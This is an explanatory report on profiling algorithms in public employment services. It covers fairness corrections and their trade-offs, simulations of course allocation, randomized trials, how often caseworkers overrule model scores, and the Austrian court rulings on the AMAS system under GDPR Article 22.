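Achterhold and colleagues then applied the four correction methods described earlier. The table shows their results in the terms used here. Each gap is the women's figure minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed-case rate | False-alarm rate | Gap in group A placements | Gap in missed cases | Gap in false alarms |
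|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 7% | 85% | +19 | +19 | −19 |
| AMAS, decisions adjusted by group | 64% | 11% | 87% | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| New model | 69% | 13% | 69% | +30 | +23 | −40 |
| New model, reweighing | 66% | 11% | 78% | +10 | +9 | −10 |
| New model, hidden-group representation | 64% | 19% | 71% | +9 | +6 | −14 |
| New model, constrained fitting | 66% | 13% | 76% | +12 | 0 | −7 |
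| New model, decisions adjusted by group | 65% | 17% | 72% | +3 | +3 | +1 |

The new model was slightly more accurate than AMAS but had wider gender gaps. Every correction narrowed all three gaps. Women were 9 points more likely than men to find work, so a gap of 9 or 10 points in group A placements roughly matches the actual difference.

According to the study's abstract, most corrections improved fairness "without compromising performance", but in the table every correction slightly reduced accuracy, by 3 points for AMAS and 3 to 5 points for the new model. The study also reports a modest drop elsewhere. All five corrected versions were less accurate than putting everyone in group B. The losses look small partly because the uncorrected models had so little accuracy to lose.

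Accuracy also does not show who is worse off after a correction. Reweighing reduced the new model's missed-case rate from 13% to 11%, so slightly fewer people lost help they needed. It also produced more false alarms, which burden the service. The hidden-group representation did the opposite, raising the missed-case rate to 19%. A jobseeker would clearly prefer reweighing, although the two corrections differ by only 2 points in accuracy.

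Constrained fitting removed the gap in missed cases and left the overall missed-case rate at 13%, but it reduced the area under the curve from 0.64 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A service might accept this if it used the scores only to separate groups A and B, but if it used them to decide whom to call first, the order would be almost random.

Adjusting AMAS's decisions by group nearly equalised the errors between women and men, but largely by making more mistakes about men. On the same assumption about the share of women, the number of women wrongly placed in group A fell from about ten to seven, while the number of men rose from almost none to about eight. In total, about five more people lost support they needed. This is a reason not to judge a correction only by the remaining gap. A service could avoid the problem by applying a stricter standard for group A to women and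 leaving men's placements alone, but it would then have to pay for more support.

The sample is so small that chance could explain much of the difference between the corrections. A 3-point loss of accuracy amounts to about six people. If a correction changed the decision for 10% of the sample, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 2.2 points, so the true loss could be zero or more than twice as large. Chance is a less likely explanation for AMAS's original 19-point gap in missed cases, which is more than three times its standard error of about 5.5 points.

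The results apply to young people in one city in 2014, and to a reconstruction of AMAS. The reconstruction took its health predictor from survey answers, for example, and treated any woman with a child as having care duties. The researchers tested the corrections only for gender, so the effect on migrants or people with disabilities is unknown, and a correction that equalises women and men could widen another gap.

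### Pay gaps in job recommendations

Gender gaps also appear in systems that recommend vacancies. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) studied recommendations based on 900,000 CVs and 12 million job adverts. The system turned words into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts, so a CV's wording could reveal a person's gender. Without a correction, the system recommended jobs with significantly lower pay to women. The researchers then trained it against a second model that tried to detect gender, as in the method of Madras and colleagues, and the pay gap disappeared. An employment service that adopted this correction would also need to check that the new recommendations suited jobseekers' skills, because a better-paid vacancy doesn't help someone who isn't qualified for it.

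### What larger audits could settle

Desiere and Struyven consider a trade-off between accuracy and fairness unavoidable, whereas Achterhold and colleagues saw no clear conflict between the two as they varied the cut-off. These results are compatible because the models and the gaps between groups differed. The Flemish model was 16 points more accurate than a lottery, and people of foreign and Belgian origin differed by about 18 points in how often they stayed out of work, so forcing equal false-alarm rates on such a model could sacrifice a good deal of useful information. The Viennese models had little useful information to begin with, and women and men differed by only 9 points. The small losses in Vienna are therefore weak evidence about how much the same corrections would reduce accuracy in Flanders.

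The German records could provide a better estimate without new data collection. They contain more than 400 times as many test cases as the Viennese sample, and the models trained on them predict well enough that a correction could reduce their accuracy. Kern and colleagues suggest testing corrections on these records as a next step. If a correction changed 10% of decisions, a service would need about 4,000 test cases for a 1-percentage-point loss of accuracy to be twice its standard error. Comparing small groups, such as foreign women over 50, would require far more cases.

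Some questions require access to a working system. The Austrian and German researchers had to build or rebuild the models they tested, and only the Flemish audit used an employment service's own predictions. Auditing a live model repeatedly could show whether gaps between groups grow or shrink as the service retrains it, and whether a correction chosen one year still works the next. It would also test the model at the service's actual cut-off. In the German study, the choice of cut-off affected the results more than most technical choices did.

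Such audits require the service to cooperate. Galdón-Clavell could examine Barcelona's agency because it agreed to take part in FINDHR, an EU-funded research project. The service must also have recorded the protected attributes that auditors want to compare, even if its model does not use them.

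## Do fairer or more accurate predictions help jobseekers?

The audits in Flanders, Germany and Vienna compared predictions with what happened to people under the existing rules, so they could not test whether a fairer or more accurate model would get more people into work. Simulations can estimate this. In one simulation using Swiss records, fairer risk scores left overall long-term unemployment almost unchanged and shifted places on good courses from women to men. Adding places on those courses and choosing a better course for each person reduced unemployment far more than any change to the scores.

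### A simulation with Swiss records

Zezulka and Genin used the same Swiss records from 2003 as Körtner and Bach. They built models on half of the records and simulated new rules on the other half, which covered 32,148 people. They counted people as long-term unemployed if they stayed out of work for twelve months after their programme began. For people who had no programme, they estimated when one would have begun.

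The simulation had four steps:

1. They estimated each person's risk of long-term unemployment under six programmes and without any. On average, vocational and computer courses reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points and language courses by about 5. Job-search and employment programmes increased it by 2 to 3 points.
2. They calculated three risk scores for everyone. One was an ordinary score, and the other two came from models constrained towards statistical parity or equal opportunity between women and men.
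3. They put everyone in a queue. One rule put the people at highest risk first, as in Flanders. The other imitated Austria's plan by starting with the middle 40% of scores and placing everyone else behind them in random order.
4. They handed out programmes from the front of the queue until the places ran out. Each person got either the best programme still available for them or one drawn at random. The simulation then repeated this with up to five times as many places.

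The constraints worked by the standards of a fairness audit. All three scores classified 64 to 65% of people correctly, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy. At a cut-off of 50%, the share of long-term unemployed people whom the ordinary score correctly identified was 17 percentage points higher among women than among men. The equal opportunity constraint reduced this difference to 4 points.

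The effects on unemployment were less favourable. The table shows the share of people who became long-term unemployed when those at highest risk were assigned to programmes first, each to the best one available. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Everyone | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Actual places, ordinary score | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
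| Actual places, statistical parity | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points |
| Actual places, equal opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times the places, ordinary score | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Five times the places, statistical parity | 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Every simulated rule helped both women and men compared with the caseworkers' assignments. Under equal opportunity, men gained slightly more, so the gap between them grew. With the actual number of places, switching from the ordinary score to the equal opportunity score would leave about 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed. Zezulka and Genin write in their abstract that the constraints also undermined efforts to lower overall unemployment, but the overall rates in their tables are almost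 identical.

### Why women lost places

Women in the Swiss records had a higher risk of long-term unemployment, so the ordinary score put more of them near the front of the queue. Their position mattered because the good courses (vocational and computer) had only 869 places in total, enough for fewer than 3% of jobseekers.

The constraints moved women's scores closer to men's. Suppose that without a constraint, a woman scores 58% and the man ranked next scores 56%. With the constraint, she might score 55% and he might score 57%. He would then get the last place on the computer course, and she would get a job-search programme that may not help her.

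Adding places widened the difference between the results of the ordinary and constrained scores. With the ordinary scores, many of the new places went to women, and the gap in unemployment between women and men almost closed. With the constrained scores, women and men got roughly equal numbers of places on the effective courses. Unemployment fell by similar amounts in both groups, so most of the gap remained.

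A supporter of equal opportunity could still defend the constraint, because the ordinary score overlooked many men who went on to spend a year or more out of work and who needed a course as much as the women did. In the simulation, the total number of long-term unemployed hardly changed, so efficiency cannot decide the matter. The choice depends on whether a service should narrow the gap between women and men or give people in equal need an equal chance of a place. A service with a legal duty to reduce women's disadvantage, as in Germany, has a reason to prefer the ordinary score.

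The result also depends on high scores leading to help, which does not happen at the lower end of AMAS. A constraint could help a disadvantaged group if a model understates that group's risk. In the German models, a constraint would probably give foreigners more places.

In the simulation, the ordinary score was approximately calibrated for women and men, so a service that chose calibration as its fairness criterion could have used the score unchanged. The simulation is therefore not evidence against every fairness criterion.

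The gap in long-term unemployment between Swiss citizens and foreigners was much wider than the gap between women and men. Under the caseworkers' assignments, 51.5% of foreigners and 35.7% of citizens became long-term unemployed, a difference of 15.8 points. Using the ordinary score to assign people, with the highest risk first and the best programme for each person, reduced the gap to 9.5 points. Foreigners' rate fell by about 7 points and citizens' by less than 1. Zezulka and Genin constrained the scores only by gender. A constraint by nationality might matter more, because the difference in risk is larger.

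### The choice of programme and the number of places

With ordinary scores, the order of the queue made little difference to overall unemployment. This table gives the share of people who became long-term unemployed, with the gap between women and men in brackets:

| | Actual places | Five times the places |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first, best programme | 38.6% (3.2 points) | 34.6% (0.9 points) |
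| Middle risk first, best programme | 38.6% (3.4 points) | 34.6% (1.2 points) |
| Highest risk first, random programme | 40.0% (3.6 points) | 38.3% (2.2 points) |
| Middle risk first, random programme | 40.2% (3.7 points) | 38.3% (2.4 points) |

Austria's employment service justified its focus on the middle group as efficient, but in the simulation this focus brought no gain over starting with the people at highest risk. The simulated rule was only a rough copy of the Austrian plan, which used two predictions and fixed cut-offs.

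Choosing the best programme for each person lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the actual number of places and by 3.7 points with five times as many places. A more accurate risk score could not replace this choice, because it improves only the order in which people are offered places.

### What the simulation assumes

Zezulka and Genin calculated the rate of long-term unemployment in group *g* under a new rule with this formula:

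P_new(*Y* = 1 | *G* = *g*) = Σ P(*Y* = 1 | *g*, *x*, *d*) × P(*x* | *g*) × P_new(*d* | *g*, *x*)

The sum covers every kind of person *x* and every programme *d*. The first term is the risk for such people after that programme, and the second is their share of the group. Both come from past records. The third is the share of such people whom the new rule would send to that programme. Each term depends on an assumption that could fail.

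The risks in the first term are right only if no unrecorded factor affected both the caseworkers' choices and jobseekers' chances of finding work. The Swiss data include who each caseworker was and how they rated the jobseeker's prospects, which makes this assumption more believable than it would be with basic records.

These risks must also stay the same when more people take the courses, which is doubtful with five times the places. The service would have to find more teachers, and 2,115 people with vocational certificates might compete for jobs that 423 people had found easily.

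The second term assumes that the mix of newly unemployed people stays the same. But if the new rule helped more women into lasting jobs, fewer women would register as unemployed again in later years. Zezulka and Genin expect this effect to be small because the unemployed are a small part of the workforce.

The third term depends on caseworkers following the rule, but they might ignore the queue or choose a different course. The random assignments serve as a lower bound on how well caseworkers would choose, and the best-programme assignments serve as an upper bound.

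Like Körtner and Bach's, the simulation used the same estimates to choose programmes and to judge the results, so it probably exaggerates the benefit. This does not explain the finding about fairness, because the same pattern appears when each person gets a randomly chosen programme. In that case, with five times the places and the people at highest risk served first, the gap was 2.2 points with ordinary scores and 3.1 points under equal opportunity. But Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, and the difference between 3.2 and 4.1 points at the actual number of places is small enough that it may not be real.

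### Why a fair model can stop being fair

Auditors test most fairness criteria on records from before a model went into use. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) showed that a model can pass such a test and fail it later, even if the same kinds of people keep registering as jobseekers. This can happen because the criteria compare predictions with who stays unemployed, and that changes when the model changes who gets help.

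In the earlier example of 1,000 migrants and 1,000 natives, the model has 60% precision and 60% recall in both groups. The service then offers every flagged person a course, which prevents a third of the cases of long-term unemployment among flagged migrants and a sixth among flagged natives.

| | Migrants | Natives |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged people who stay unemployed, before the course | 240 | 120 |
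| Flagged people who stay unemployed, after the course | 160 | 100 |
| Missed cases | 160 | 80 |
| Precision, before and after | 60%, then 40% | 60%, then 50% |
| Recall, before and after | 60%, then 50% | 60%, then 56% |

The course prevented 80 cases among migrants and 20 among natives. The model flags the same people as before, but on the new records it no longer satisfies equal opportunity or predictive parity. An auditor who saw only those records might conclude that it neglects migrants.

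Zezulka and Genin write that a model satisfying equalized odds or equal predictive values in training will necessarily violate that criterion in use. Mishler and Dalmasso say only that it may. The example supports Mishler and Dalmasso, because if the course had prevented a third of the cases in both groups, recall and precision would have fallen equally. Statistical parity is unaffected either way, since it depends only on who gets flagged.

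Mishler and Dalmasso use home loans as an example. Their model predicts who will become a homeowner, and a loan multiplies a person's odds of becoming one by ten. In one simulation, lenders approve more applicants from the poorer group who were predicted not to become homeowners. Many of them then buy homes, so the model's negative predictions become less accurate for that group, and the model looks less fair as lenders do more to help.

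The same mechanism can mislead a service that retrains its model. In Mishler and Dalmasso's formula, the risk in the records is an average of the risks with and without help:

Recorded risk = (1 − *e*) × risk without help + *e* × risk with help

Here *e* is the share of such people who get help. Suppose a course cuts the risk for a certain kind of jobseeker from 50% to 30%. If 10% of them attend, the recorded risk is 48%. If the service uses the model and sends 80% of them, the recorded risk falls to 34%. A model retrained on these records accurately predicts 34%. If the service offers the course only to people with a score of at least 40%, these jobseekers lose it because it was working, and their risk returns to 50%.

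Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen to jobseekers without help and defining the fairness criteria by that outcome. Recall would then remain at 60% for both migrants and natives in the example. But the service would have to estimate this outcome for everyone who received help, which requires the same assumptions as the Swiss simulation.

Changes in the population can also make a fairer policy worthwhile. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied a lender whose decisions affect applicants' future credit scores. Accepting more people from a disadvantaged group costs the lender money at first, but it can pay off if the loans improve those people's finances enough. An employment service could similarly benefit if a course for people at high risk kept them from registering again. The comparison is loose because unemployed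 people do not repay the service for the course.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's predictions can become more accurate because applicants' finances have got worse, making their failures easier to predict. A profiling model could become more accurate in the same way if the people it excluded from courses stayed unemployed as predicted.

### Better predictions or more places

An employment service with extra money could spend it on improving its model or on screening more jobseekers. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) develops a way to compare the two. It measures a system's value, *V*, by recall, the share of the people most in need whom the system identifies. *V* depends on α, the share of jobseekers the service can screen, and on *R*², the share of the variation in time out of work that the model explains. An *R*²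 of 0 means the predictions carry no information, and an *R*² of 1 means they are perfect.

The prediction-access ratio compares an increase in capacity with an improvement in the predictions:

Ratio = [*V*(α + Δα, *R*²) − *V*(α, *R*²)] / [*V*(α, *R*² + Δ*R*²) − *V*(α, *R*²)]

Suppose that screening another 10% of jobseekers would find 15 more of every 100 high-risk jobseekers, and that raising *R*² by 0.10 would find 5 more. The ratio is 15/5 = 3, so the service should screen more people unless that costs more than three times as much as improving the model.

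In a simplified mathematical model, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that a small increase in the number of people a service can screen usually helps it find at least as many additional people in need as an equally small improvement in its predictions' *R*². This holds, for instance, when *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the people in need are between 3% and 50% of the population, and the service can screen no more people than are in need. Better predictions matter most at the extremes of accuracy. A service that chooses people at random gains a lot from even a basic model, and one with almost perfect predictions can still gain from a further improvement if it has just enough capacity for everyone in need.

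They then used German records of 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a gradient boosting model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days each person would be unemployed, and tested it on spells from 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of these long spells, and screening 25% found 56%.

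About 15% of jobseekers stay unemployed for over a year. To find at least 75% of them, the service would need to screen roughly 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the size of the high-risk group. Of every 100 jobseekers, it would screen about 40, of whom about 11 would become long-term unemployed and 29 would find work or leave the register sooner. At this level of accuracy, adding capacity was the better option by this ratio over a wide range, and its advantage was greatest when the service could screen few people.

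A decision tree with four levels of questions did nearly as well. It lost between 1% and 8% of the value, depending on how many people the service screened, and the service could make up that loss by screening slightly more people. Such a tree fits on one sheet of paper, so a caseworker could explain it to a jobseeker.

These results measure how many people the service finds but not how many it helps. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that a false alarm does no harm, which would not hold for compulsory courses or checks. If a service screened another 25% of its jobseekers but could offer them only job-search programmes that raised their risk, as in the Swiss estimates, finding more people would make things worse.

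### Which data are worth collecting

In a follow-up, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to a planner's decisions about which data to collect, how much help to give each person and whose gains should count for most. They calculated the best result achievable with each combination of these choices and compared it with the cost. If money spent on capacity brings more benefit than the same money spent on data, the planner should move some of the budget to capacity.

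For Germany, the researchers sorted the predictors into five groups, from basic personal details to long work histories. Records of people's past contact with the employment agency brought most of the gain from prediction, and the other four groups added little. The researchers had no data on actual costs, so they assumed that each group of data cost as much as screening another 5% of jobseekers. Under that assumption, an agency with a small budget should obtain its own contact records first and spend the rest on screening more people.

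In the second application, cash transfers in Ethiopia, the advice depends heavily on the goal. The planner could spend money on surveys to identify poor households, at $13 each, or on $100 transfers to more households. If the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, a typical programme already divided its budget well between the two, and spending on both should grow together. If the goal gave more weight to gains for poorer households, much of the early budget should go to surveys.

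The German analysis used the first kind of goal, giving the same credit for finding someone who would be unemployed for thirteen months as for finding someone who would be unemployed for four years. A service that gave more weight to finding the second person, as in Körtner and Bach's inequality-averse formula, might benefit more from better predictions than the German results suggest.

### Training for migrants in Flanders

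A service that relied on agency records could overlook the people who gain most from training. In Flanders, Cockx and colleagues estimated that short vocational training added 5.8 months of work over 30 months for people born abroad and 2.1 months for people born in Belgium. The group with the largest gains had been registered as unemployed for an average of less than two months in the previous ten years. Most of them had arrived recently, so their short records did not mean that they found work easily.

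Cockx and colleagues simulated new programme assignments with the same number of places. Giving priority to the people with the largest gains raised employment by 13.6% among those whose assignment changed. When priority for full programmes went to the people with the most past unemployment, the increase was 6.6%. Past unemployment is a plausible measure of need, but using it gave many recent migrants low priority.

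Caseworkers did not assign courses to the people who would gain most either. Their assignments produced an average of 16.1 months of work per person, the same as random assignment. The employment service set job-placement targets, such as having 70% of participants in work within six months of a course. Such targets can encourage caseworkers to choose people who would have found a job anyway.

Cockx and colleagues also tested a short rule that caseworkers could follow. It used age, country of birth, knowledge of Dutch and recent work in Belgium, and achieved nearly 80% of the employment gain of the best complex rule. It gave almost all the course places to recent migrants over 28. This would help a disadvantaged group, but the rule uses origin directly, and Belgian-born jobseekers would lose courses that help them too. Requiring equal access across groups could reduce employment more in Flanders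 than it did in the earlier Swiss test, because the groups in Flanders benefit so unequally from the courses.

The three programmes had places for only about 6% of jobseekers in the simulation, so even the best assignment rule raised the average for all jobseekers only from 16.1 to 16.4 months. Sending nearly everyone on short vocational training would have raised it to 19.4 months, if the courses had still worked as well at that scale.

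### When one jobseeker takes another's job

A training course may stop working when many jobseekers take it, because of displacement. A trained jobseeker sometimes gets a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have got. The course then helps one person at the other's expense, and total employment stays the same.

Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and the employment service trains half of them. Within a year, 70 of the trained people and 35 of the others find work. Without the course, 50 people in each half would have found work, so the trained half gained 20 jobs and the other half lost 15. The town gained 5 jobs overall, although comparing the two halves suggests that the course raised people's chances of finding work by 35 percentage points.

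The Swiss and Flemish estimates cannot detect such losses, because they assume that one person's course does not affect another's chances. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that a programme could work mainly by helping some people at others' expense, and would then have no effect if everybody took part. They cite *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, in which Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) report a clustered experiment that randomized groups of people as well as individuals. This design can measure displacement by comparing untrained jobseekers in places with many participants to jobseekers in places with none.

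Displacement also affects fairness. If women train for office jobs for which most other applicants are women, their gains may come at other women's expense, leaving the gender gap almost unchanged. Some displacement may be acceptable, though. If someone who would have been unemployed for two years gets a job ahead of someone who finds another within a month, the total number of jobs is the same, but long-term unemployment falls.

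### What a randomized trial would have to measure

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning local offices to different systems. Some offices would continue as before, some would use ordinary risk scores, and others would use either scores that meet a fairness criterion or estimates of how much each person would gain from a programme. All would need the same number of places on each programme, because otherwise better results could come from a bigger budget rather than better decisions. Because people look for work less while they attend a course, the trial would have to follow them for two or three years. It would also have to record outcomes for people the model did not flag, and for other jobseekers nearby who might miss out on jobs that participants get.

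Several randomized trials come close to testing whether fairer or more accurate predictions help jobseekers. The Swiss pilot in Fribourg randomized which forecasts caseworkers saw, but this did not change which programmes jobseekers attended. In Rhode Island, officials randomly selected benefit claimants for compulsory re-employment services each week from February 2022 to September 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) compares 11,700 selected claimants with 11,849 others. The comparison tests the services rather than the use of a risk score to choose who gets them, but it shows that an agency can randomize as part of its weekly routine.

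Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, ran a trial with the French employment service and 52,465 jobseekers. They used a model to predict who was too pessimistic about finding work. Some of these people received a message encouraging them to search harder and apply for better-paid jobs. Among those who had been searching little, the message raised the chance of re-employment by 2.9 percentage points. Among those with low wage expectations, it raised the chance of accepting a job that paid more than the lowest wage they had originally wanted by 5.3 points. A trial that counted only exits from unemployment would have missed this second benefit. But messages are not scarce, so the researchers did not have to ration them.

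The closest trial of an allocation system concerns refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends a Swiss canton for each newly placed refugee or family. The system predicts their chances of employment in each canton and looks for the best overall match. From January 2020 to June 2023, placement officers randomly received either its recommendation or one drawn without employment predictions. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which type of recommendation it was. The two halves of the trial had separate but identical sets of canton quotas, so the system could not succeed by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

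Over three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and the system raised this by 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The system had no clear effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had changed the labour market since the training data were collected. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points.

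An employment service could copy Bansak and colleagues' design, although they did not test a risk score or compare fairness criteria. The separate quotas would be especially useful because they would show whether a model improves the use of existing places. The comparison covers only refugees, so it does not measure whether they took jobs from other people in the same canton.

A trial of fairness constraints would need a very large sample. The Swiss simulation predicts that imposing equal opportunity would widen the gender gap by 0.9 points with the actual number of places. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the trial would need nearly 100,000 jobseekers for each version of the system, and more if it randomised whole offices instead of individuals. With five times as many places, the predicted difference rises to 2.1 points, and about 18,000 jobseekers per version would be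 enough.

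## Can caseworkers, jobseekers and courts correct the errors?

Employment services that use profiling usually promise that a caseworker makes the final decision. In principle, the caseworker can correct a wrong score, and a jobseeker who is still treated unfairly can complain or go to court. Caseworkers in Sweden departed from about one recommendation in seven, while those in Poland changed fewer than one in a hundred. Austrian courts took five years to decide that caseworkers' discretion made the AMAS profiling system lawful. But caseworkers and courts hearing individual cases are likely to miss errors that appear only when someone compares whole groups.

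### How often caseworkers overrule the model

The most detailed figures come from Sweden, where caseworkers had largely ignored an earlier profiling tool. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studies 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022 with a newer model. The model uses 26 predictors to estimate whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. The caseworker sees only a recommendation that the person should search independently or join a programme, and the score stays hidden.

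| Recommendation | Decisions | Caseworker decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Search independently | 118,618 | 9.3% (about 11,000) |
| Join a programme | 12,087 | 53.7% (about 6,500) |
| All | 130,705 | 13.5% |

Caseworkers added help more often than they withheld it, so the share of jobseekers in programmes rose from 9% to nearly 13%. Even so, more than half of the people the model recommended for a programme did not get one. This figure may be too high, because the service did not record the caseworker's decision and Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months. If someone found a job before the programme began, the caseworker could be wrongly counted as having overruled the model.

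Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. The most common reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job. These people found full-time work far more often than the average jobseeker would have without a programme, so the caseworkers were correcting for information missing from the records. In another 502 cases, caseworkers judged that the person had good job prospects, and they were right more often than chance would predict. But in 195 cases the jobseeker had declined the help, and only about 24% of these people found full-time work within six months.

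Overall, employment did not improve when caseworkers overruled the model. Swedish jobseekers book a time slot and get whichever caseworker is free, so it is close to random whether they meet one who often overrules the model. This let Rambjer compare results between caseworkers. Going from never overruling the model to overruling it at the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Only 20% of caseworkers were better than the model at picking people who could find work on their own. The study left out people under 25 and those who registered at local offices, who generally had worse prospects, so caseworkers may do better with jobseekers whose problems are harder to record.

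The caseworkers also changed who got help:

| Share assigned to a programme | Model's recommendation | Caseworkers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Rambjer considers the model biased in favour of immigrants, because the gap in recommendations was wider than the difference in the groups' average job prospects. The wider gap is not conclusive evidence of bias, because the model recommends programmes only to people with very low scores, and a modest difference in averages can produce a large difference at the bottom. If both groups' prospects followed bell curves of equal width, averages half a standard deviation apart would be enough to put about 16% of one group and 7% of the other below the cutoff.

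Caseworkers nearly closed the gap between immigrants and natives, but natives' employment fell and immigrants' employment did not clearly change. Someone who wants equal shares for both groups would welcome the narrower gap, but someone who judges by benefit would not. Caseworkers also turned a small advantage for women into an advantage for men.

In Poland, caseworkers had a similar formal power but changed fewer than one in a hundred of the computer's classifications, according to a 2015 study by Niklas and colleagues that Panoptykon published. They had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. Before the reform, staff had chosen fairly freely among jobseekers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, note that about 90% of the unemployed belonged to a legal priority group, while fewer than 13% got a programme.

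Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also compared the Polish algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply, and found discrepancies that went well beyond what programming required. The ministry and the employment service, not programmers, made many of the choices behind these discrepancies. A caseworker who looks only at one jobseeker's answers cannot notice that the scoring rule departs from the law.

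Staff can also ignore a model almost entirely. In a Swiss trial that Rambjer cites, randomly chosen caseworkers received a computer's advice on which programme to choose. They followed it so rarely that their clients' employment did not differ significantly from other jobseekers'.

### Time, training and trust

Few studies examine why caseworkers accept or reject scores. Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services*, screened 2,893 articles and found only nine qualitative studies that met their criteria, from Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The studies used interviews, observation and workshops, so they can explain how staff work but not how often staff overrule a model. Several are about dashboards or case-management software, not risk scores.

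The review's French study found that advisers in the same service used the profiling tool differently. Some ignored it and entered the data afterwards, some used it to check their own judgement, and others left most of the assessment to it. Older advisers with civil-servant status were more reluctant to use it than younger ones. New recruits got nine days of training, mainly on the computer systems. With so little preparation, they may lack the experience to know when to reject a score, even if they have the right to.

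Correcting a score also takes time. Dutch caseworkers had to search files by hand for information that their dashboard lacked, and their caseloads did not always leave time for this. In Denmark, caseworkers spent half their time collecting and recording information. According to Achterhold and colleagues, AMAS was partly meant to let caseworkers handle more cases, which could have left them less time to question each score.

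*Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, a study of counsellors in Portugal, likewise warns that combining an algorithm with human judgement may create new complications with unclear consequences.

Jobseekers can try to persuade their caseworker. In a German workshop that the review covers, participants said they had obtained funding by convincing a counsellor face to face. This favours people who argue well and speak the language. Swedish caseworkers must listen to a jobseeker's objections, but a jobseeker who still refuses a programme can face a benefit sanction. Austrian rules required caseworkers to record any disagreement about a jobseeker's chances.

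### The lawsuit over the Austrian system

The legal dispute over AMAS was about how much a caseworker's final say counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

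Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS on 16 August 2020. The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021, when caseworkers were due to start having to use the system, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the Supreme Administrative Court's ruling (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority argued that profiling produces new information about a person, so a law must expressly allow it. The authority also saw a breach of Article 22, because some caseworkers might rely on the score alone and only internal guidelines gave them the final say, which it considered too weak a safeguard.

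On 18 December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It found that existing law already allowed the employment service to use these data to assess jobseekers, with or without a computer. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. The authority had objected that short appointments would lead caseworkers to copy the scores. The court replied that this concerned how the service supervised its staff and did not make the system itself unlawful.

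The authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court waited for the EU's Court of Justice to decide a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to banks. The banks decided whether to lend, but a low score almost always led them to refuse. On 7 December 2023, the EU court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another party's action depends heavily on it. If Article 22 applied only to the bank's decision, the agency could avoid the rules, and the bank would often be unable to explain the score.

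Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court applied this to AMAS. It agreed that the service had a legal basis for processing jobseekers' data, including health data. But it overturned the lower court's judgment because a caseworker's final say was no longer enough to avoid Article 22. If the score largely determined a person's group, and the group significantly affected the person, the score was an automated decision. The law governing the employment service contained no exception permitting such decisions.

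In this judgment, the court sent the case back because nobody had established which other factors caseworkers would consider and how much weight they would give them. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, interpret the judgment as classifying AMAS as an automated decision, but its wording is less definite.

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court decided that the score would not have been decisive. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the court relied on several safeguards:

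- Caseworkers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing the person's chances.
- Their training told them to consider things that AMAS left out, such as motivation, debt, housing and detailed qualifications.
- They could correct the result, and the system could not overwrite their correction.
- Each office tracked corrections, so that managers could step in if staff accepted every score.
- Jobseekers could take complaints to an ombudsman.

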